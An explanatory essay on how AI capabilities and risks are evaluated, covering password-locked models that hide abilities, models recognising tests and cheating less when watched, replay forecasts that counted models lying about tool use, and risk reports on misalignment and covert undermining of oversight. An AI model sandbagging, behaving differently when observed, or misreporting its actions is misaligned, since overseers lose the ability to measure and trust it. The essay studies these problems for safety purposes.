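More computing time lets a model make more attempts. A small programming model that wrote a million programs for each problem beat a model that took about 100 times as much computing power to train but wrote only a thousand. The small model could submit only ten of the million, so the method also depended on choosing them well.

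Several copies of a model can also divide up a job and share what they learn. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers put agents run by language models in a simulated town and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed the invitations to one another and turned up together. A test of a single copy couldn't have shown whether they would manage this. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't work well here either, because no amount of extra training lets a model browse the web or run programs if nobody has given it the tools to do so.

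Most of the one-time costs were below 1% of the original training cost. People who can't afford to train a frontier model can therefore improve one after its release, perhaps with a technique that its testers didn't try.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson's team ran no experiments and relied on published results, for which researchers may have chosen tests that suited their techniques. The measure also becomes enormous when extra training barely helps with a task. For one maths test, a fitted trend gave a gain of 1.2 million, and the team thought some of the figures from this method were implausibly high. They also suspected that techniques overlap, so a gain of 20 from tools and one of 9 from prompting would probably not multiply to 180.

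A more recent study of public leaderboards by Zhang and colleagues estimated the gap by comparing the scores of models fresh from the first stage of training with the best scores that later training had achieved from similar computing power. The models with only first-stage training came close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but fell far below them on competition maths and following instructions. If dangerous tasks depend more on reasoning through many steps than on recalling facts, the gap for those tasks is probably closer to the one for maths. The set-up still matters for the strongest models too. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got very different scores on two set-ups of ARC-AGI-3.

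### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Normally nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. They then tried different methods of recovering the full performance without the password, and compared the results with how well each model did when given the password. The main tasks were programming, maths, explaining errors in computer code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

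Further training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Doing the same on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of the right option teaches a model much less than a whole program does.

Training on one branch of maths also restored performance on the others, and training on maths problems helped to restore it on programming. This often worked even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

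Recovery was less complete in several cases:

- When the solutions came from a mediocre model, performance often stayed well below the level with the password, however many solutions the researchers used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 in a similar way, with examples from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions from those tests.
- On explaining errors in code, even good examples left a large gap.
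- Without example solutions, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but did worse in maths, where the locked model imitated one so weak that it rarely found a correct solution to reward. A model locked into producing random text didn't recover at all.
- Small models that had learned the lock from the start of training, on a toy task, needed two to four times as many examples as models that had learned it later.

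These results are a good reason to let outside testers train a model as well as prompt it. A tester limited to prompts can't use the method that worked best, so its failure to find an ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. But a password is a simple trigger, and an ability that ordinary training happens to leave hidden may depend on context in more complicated ways. The researchers had also just trained their models to do these tasks well, which probably made the abilities easier to recover. A developer can make a model underperform in tests on purpose, and the experiments didn't cover one who also tries to stop testers from recovering the hidden abilities.

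The researchers had also chosen which abilities to test, could get good solutions from GPT-4 or an answer key, and could mark the results. Testers who have never thought of an ability have no examples of it to train on and no way to score it. Training a model on one subject may bring out its ability in another, but testers will notice only if they set a problem in the second subject. If a model surpasses human experts at some task, the testers may be unable to write a good enough solution or even to recognise one.

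### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading what it writes while it works, or examining its internal activity.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first large benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked nine frontier models which were which. The usual score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task.

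Li's team repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. The benchmark has its own elicitation problem, because questions that worked well for one model did poorly for another, lowering scores by up to 0.08. The style of the model that produced a transcript also affected the answers, and every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most likely to be real. The public conversations in the collection may differ from what a company's users send.

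A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted. What it writes while working can provide evidence that it did, but it may also recognise a test without writing so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with published weights and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and prompts with a strong internal signal were hardly more likely to lead to a remark about testing. The internal pattern may also partly reflect differences in subject and style between test questions and real conversations.

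Developers now report such measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, internal activity suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In 6.5% of individual turns, it showed clear internal signs of suspicion but did not mention them, and it mentioned a suspicion in 1.1%. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough that, with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour.

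Anthropic found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a specific choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The April figure used a different measure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum author cheema (2026) complained that the system card contained very little about how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

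Models' awareness that they are being tested has already made some tests unusable. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail and other crimes, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator later declined to assess another frontier model's alignment for a similar reason.

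The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. The forum author peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice told it, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice called it very tentative.

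Other studies found smaller effects. One found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In experiments that *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews, only five of 25 models noticeably changed how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation. The review also reports that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. If that holds generally, awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for predicting how a model will behave than for measuring what it can do.

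When a model behaves much better in tests it recognises, test results can be very misleading. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it cheat in 9.7% of runs (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%). If it mistakes only 10% of real work for a test, users will see it cheat in 31.3% of cases (0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34%). Running the test a thousand more times would make the 9.7% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the rate users see.

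Testers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signs of awareness and check whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which the behaviour changed. Outside testers who can use a model only through a company's servers can't run this check.

### How large a safety margin would have to be

Developers can respond to the gap by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a safety buffer and cited Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed half the tasks.

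The formula for the time horizon gives an idea of how much protection the 10% rule provides. If β is 1, a model succeeds 10% of the time on tasks nine times as long as those it completes half the time, so the rule gives a ninefold margin. If β is 2, success falls off faster with length and the margin is only threefold. The margin therefore depends on β, which testers have to estimate.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon, with the best possible elicitation, reaches 80 hours. The table shows when a company would have to act if its tests understate the horizon by a given factor, and how much earlier that is at the growth rate METR measured in November 2026.

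| Best attainable horizon divided by tested horizon | Tested horizon at which to act | Time before tests would show 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 hours | 3.6 months |
| 5 | 16 hours | 8.4 months |
| 20 | 4 hours | 15.6 months |

In this example, a company whose model scored 27 hours, the longest horizon METR found that month, could wait if the true factor were 2 but should already have acted if it were 5.

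No experiment has settled which factor is right. The compute-equivalent gains can't be used as factors here, because multiplying a model's training compute by 20 doesn't necessarily multiply its time horizon by 20. The gains also vary widely. A single technique gave a gain of about 5 on some tests and over 67 on others. Password-locked models could help by showing how much of a known ability a company's own methods fail to recover, but the result might not apply to abilities hidden in other ways.

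The margin also has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable maths scores for models of one size, and these rose so much in a few years that adding a generous 20 points to the early models' test scores would have given far too low an estimate. Some of the rise, however, came from better models of the same size rather than better use of old ones.

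Developers do revise such judgements after surprises. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

A very large margin would cover most of these errors, but with a factor of 20, the company in the example would restrict its models more than a year before its tests showed 80 hours. If the true factor were 2, most of those restrictions would fall on harmless models. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can use a smaller margin if it monitors how people use a model and can withdraw access when someone finds a better technique. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that option, so its margin has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people keep copies.

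## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

A safety margin allows for what a model could do at its best, but a developer also needs to know how often the model will do something harmful in everyday use. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen many times a day after release.

### What a clean test shows

If a model fails on each query independently with probability p, it gets through n queries without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use it when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in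 trials.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. Treating the limit as an estimate can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is.

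The rule also holds only if the tester would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was before they trust a count of zero. If a program that grades a model's answers misses half of the harmful ones, 10,000 trials with no recorded failures are consistent with up to 600,000 failures in a billion uses.

### The limits of reliability testing

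Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is far too little data for a precise estimate.

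Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

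One way to make a program more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions and use the majority answer. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. Failures may also be related when a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and adds a filter. If each lets through one harmful request in a thousand, the pair lets through one in a million only if the requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter.

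Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an engineer should believe after a clean test. For someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours can't claim an even chance of a million unless they believed roughly that before the test started.

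That belief could come from the developer's record, but records are usually short. If a method has produced ten reliable systems in ten attempts, a similar calculation gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that the eleventh will be reliable. Even this figure holds only if the new system resembles the old ones. Engineers also can't test software as they test a bridge, by loading it well beyond what it will have to carry, because software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than under excessive stress.

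These arguments are about how reliable people can show a system to be, and it may be much more reliable than that. They depend on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant, that the tests resemble real use and that the testers recognise every failure. Butler and Finelli point out that the problem gets harder if the failure rate changes over time.

A language model is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because three billion queries is roughly a day or two of traffic, whereas nobody can fly an aircraft for a million years. But someone has to write those queries and judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts about such tests concerned the test equipment and the method of deciding which outputs are correct. They also said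 they had not set a fixed limit on what tests can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

Not every use requires extreme reliability. In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on such reliability. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure.

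### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts every safe answer the same, although some come much closer to failure than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal most of the time and dangerous instructions occasionally. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. If that probability is one in 10,000, a test that tries the query once will nearly always miss the behaviour.

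*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing each question only once can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful questions to five small models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it chose the most likely token at each step. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

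Jones's team used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures at larger scales. Their method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for rare extremes. The largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of a few standard patterns, even when the sample as a whole has no simple shape. For the pattern that Jones's team assumed,

−ln Q(n) = K / n^c

Only one query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), so Q(n) is roughly the highest probability a developer should expect among n queries. The researchers fitted the constants K and c to the ten highest values in a small test. In the made-up example below, the tester has measured the first two rows, between which −ln Q falls by a quarter. Each further tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln Q by a quarter again.

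| Number of queries | −ln Q | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 18.4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10.4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 7.8 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 5.8 | 1 in 340 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but the elicitation probabilities would still show that the risk rises quickly with the number of queries.

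The main experiments covered instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude built to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers calculated how likely several Claude models were to answer with a specific sentence of instructions, or with a revealing keyword in it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts and checked them against a larger set of 10,000 to 500,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries in the smaller set, including the many that posed almost no risk.

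| What they forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

Many of these probabilities were far too small for an error of a factor of 50 to matter, because the model had to produce one exact sentence. The forecasts also improved with larger tests. When Jones and colleagues extended results from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

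In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But an answer that contains the keyword may still give instructions that wouldn't work.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, varying the standing instructions that a business might give it. When no instructions in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, only slightly better than the 18 points for estimates based on the bell curve.

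Jones and colleagues thought the method could extend to billions of queries, but they had no results at that scale. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, while their longest check was 5,000-fold, from 100 queries to 500,000. Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that a model of failures that fits at moderate reliability may not hold at very high reliability. A fit to ten points can also change considerably from one test set to another.

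### Cheaper estimates and the effect of wording

Drawing thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell's team reduced the number needed with importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, drew answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer to correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

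They used this method to measure how much a question's wording matters. They asked another model to reword each harmful question in 25 ways, without tricks meant to defeat safeguards. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million. The highest estimate among the rewordings was 19%, for one that asked how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread".

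A developer that tested only the original wording would badly underestimate the risk. Angell and colleagues therefore combined estimates for many queries and, like Jones's team, used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among queries they had held back. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers had divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most questions had versions in both groups. The method requires access to a model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

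### Replaying real conversations

However many test questions researchers write, they may differ from what users ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to solve this by using real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grading program checked it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once the model was released, they applied the same grading program to real conversations with it.

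The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts before looking at the results. They did so after the model's release because they had improved the method in the meantime. The table shows the number of cases per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Predicted, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
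|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser to do sums while pretending to have searched for information. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the study.

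Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay correctly predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, correctly predicted seven.

Replay was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. The simplest alternative is to assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It was, however, more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a forecast for these categories, but nobody knows for certain which they are until after release.

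Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, so that only the two systems differed, the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, so later forecasts may be more accurate.

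Replay also largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, because the conversations are real. It is harder to use with agents, which edit files and send messages, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers gave another model access to a copy of the code and had it imitate the tools' responses. A model acting as judge then picked the imitation as the real session 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

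Outside evaluators generally can't get a company's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but WildChat consists of chats with ChatGPT, so it may be less useful for evaluating other companies' models or agents.

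A replay is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Even if it appeared, the researchers would have to recognise it. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour occurring in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. The audit could miss a failure just below that rate, which would happen almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

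### Assumptions about users and models

All of these estimates depend on the test queries resembling later ones. If one query in 100,000 comes from a skilled attacker and a tenth of those queries succeed, the overall failure rate is one in a million. A test of 10,000 queries sampled from this mix has about a 1% chance of including even one successful attack, while a billion uses would include about 1,000. If a successful method spreads and attackers' queries become ten times as common, that number rises to about 10,000, even though the model has not changed.

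Attackers also learn from their failures. The rule of three treats queries as independent draws, but an attacker who gets a refusal will reword the request, keep whatever works and share it. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt like this. Ordinary use changes too, as people find new tasks for a model or connect it to new tools.

Researchers also have to define a behaviour before they can count it. Jones's team chose the target sentences and keywords in advance, and Williams's team wrote instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour. Replay can help find new kinds of misbehaviour, because researchers can search the replies for anything strange. Williams and colleagues found that such a search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this was only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and they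 already knew about it when they ran the check.

Finally, the model has to behave in use as it did in the test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and a developer can change a released model's standing instructions at any time. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because of such changes. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecasts with current queries. This would catch gradual changes in use, but a sudden change could cause harm before the forecasts were updated.

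## Turning capability scores into probabilities of harm

A regulator who learns that a model finds 60% of the planted flaws in a test program, or gives a harmful answer once in a million queries, still doesn't know how many people will be hurt. To find out, someone has to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do.

AI companies' safety plans mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of calculating the probability of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that such thresholds apply to what a model can do, not to the risk itself. A company that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it. Murray's team, at the research organisation SaferAI, tries to estimate the damage in dollars. Anthropic instead breaks the danger into parts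 and rates most of them in words, from "very low" to "high".

### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyber attacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. With help from four security specialists, the team settled on nine.
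2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The team split the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the stages of an attack.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past cases and intelligence on current threats.
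4. Choose measures of AI capability. The team used Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, built from real flaws that companies had paid people to find.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

A made-up scenario shows how the factors work together.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
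|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $43 million | 4.3 times |

The total more than quadruples even though no factor more than doubles. The chance of success can itself double through small improvements at each stage of an attack. If an attack has five stages and each works 40% of the time, the whole attack works about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Raising each stage to 46% brings that to about 2%. A capability threshold on any one stage could miss this change.

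For step 5, the team ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. Nine cybersecurity specialists gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine scenarios, with a moderated discussion in between. Each estimate included a best guess and a range. The team also used language models to simulate experts with various backgrounds and estimate many more factors than the specialists had time for. One human specialist checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

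The simulation produces a range for the total by drawing a random value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplying the values. It repeats this many times for each expert and pools the results. Analysts can then make statements of the form "there is a 10% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Each statement is one point on the curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

Once experts have linked benchmark scores to estimates of damage, an analyst can look up the estimate for a new model without reconvening them. This works only while the benchmark still distinguishes between strong models.

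### How far the errors spread

Suppose each of the four factors could be up to three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong by the full amount in the same direction, their product would be wrong by a factor of 81 (3⁴). But if the errors are independent, some will usually cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four equal errors produce a combined error twice the size of one, which here is a factor of nine (3²).

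The errors are probably not independent. An expert who overrates AI is likely to overestimate the number of attackers, their attempts and their success. Simulating one expert at a time, as Murray's team did, keeps some of these linked guesses together, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

The table shows how much the link matters when the central estimate is $10 million a year. The figures are based on the assumptions that each factor's threefold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

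| Correlation between the errors | Error in the total, either way | 90% range | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times | $1.1 million to $90 million | $24 million |
| 0.5 | 32 times | $310,000 to $320 million | $93 million |
| Complete | 81 times | $120,000 to $810 million | $350 million |

The average is above the central estimate in every row because a few very expensive possibilities raise it. A regulator who capped expected annual damage would therefore base policy largely on the most extreme values, for which the experts have the least evidence.

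According to Murray and colleagues, the estimates of uplift from the specialists in the Delphi study varied much more for factors with no natural limit (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than for the chances of success, which can't exceed 100%. The spread also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method is least precise about the most capable models.

The simulated experts gave similar estimates to the humans for the chances of success, but often estimated much less uplift in the quantities. Their estimates of total risk were lower, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for very capable AI, but this is a poor reason to trust them more, because language models are trained on much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

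In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without it. It was significantly higher still with a model that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. Neither amateurs nor well-resourced groups consistently gained more from AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Since the human specialists estimated uplift for only one scenario, comparisons among the nine depend mainly on the simulated experts' estimates.

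Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They published the figures so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements. Someone who thinks the total is ten times too high has to say which factor is wrong, and others can then look for evidence on that factor.

The comparisons may also be more reliable than the totals. If the experts overestimated the number of attackers threefold in every scenario, all the dollar figures would be wrong but the ranking of scenarios would stay the same. A security team could still use the ranking to decide which defences to strengthen first.

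### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026, Anthropic again rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for its previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, raised the rating to "low".

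For the August assessment, Anthropic split the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models into three parts: harm through eight listed pathways, harm through unlisted pathways, and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately puts into a model. Most of the argument concerns the listed pathways, which include sabotage of safety research and interference in the decisions of major governments. Anthropic rated the risk from unlisted pathways low, essentially because its staff had looked hard for other pathways, and the risk from deliberate misalignment low because few people would have both the means and a motive.

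For the eight listed pathways, Anthropic distinguished misalignment it had already seen from two kinds that might exist unnoticed, one that would affect a model's behaviour across many situations and one that would affect it only in particular ones. The expected harm from each is the product of three terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm to be expected if it does | Chance that safeguards fail |
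|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Anthropic accepted that its models were misaligned in some ways but still rated the overall risk low, because it judged that the misbehaviour it had observed would do little harm and that safeguards would probably catch the serious cases.

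Many of the ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. Nobody has seen severe misalignment in the models, which is good evidence that there is none if they lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much less reassuring a clean result is when an investigation is less likely to catch a misaligned model. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is severely misaligned, and an investigation finds nothing. The suspicion should fall to about 1% if the investigation would have exposed a misaligned model 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if it would have done so 30% of the time. An error in the central claim would therefore raise several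 of the other ratings at once, much as correlated errors do in the dollar calculation.

Anthropic raised the overall rating mainly because of recent incidents, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made Anthropic less confident that only deliberate training would make models severely misaligned. When it published the assessment, Anthropic also had not yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute. The new rating therefore partly reflects greater uncertainty, not only evidence that the models had become more dangerous.

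Anthropic lists among the limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change would weaken one of Anthropic's main reasons for thinking severe misalignment unlikely, that earlier models had not shown it. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation from a developer's record has the same weakness.

Anthropic also rated the risks from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of these weapons after discovering that one of its protective filters had had a gap for eleven months. The earlier rating was wrong because of an ordinary operating mistake, which better tests of the model would not have revealed.

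### METR's reviews

METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February 2026, on the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger from a large speed-up in AI research before full automation.

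METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report. It agreed because its own tests later suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked only for minor changes.

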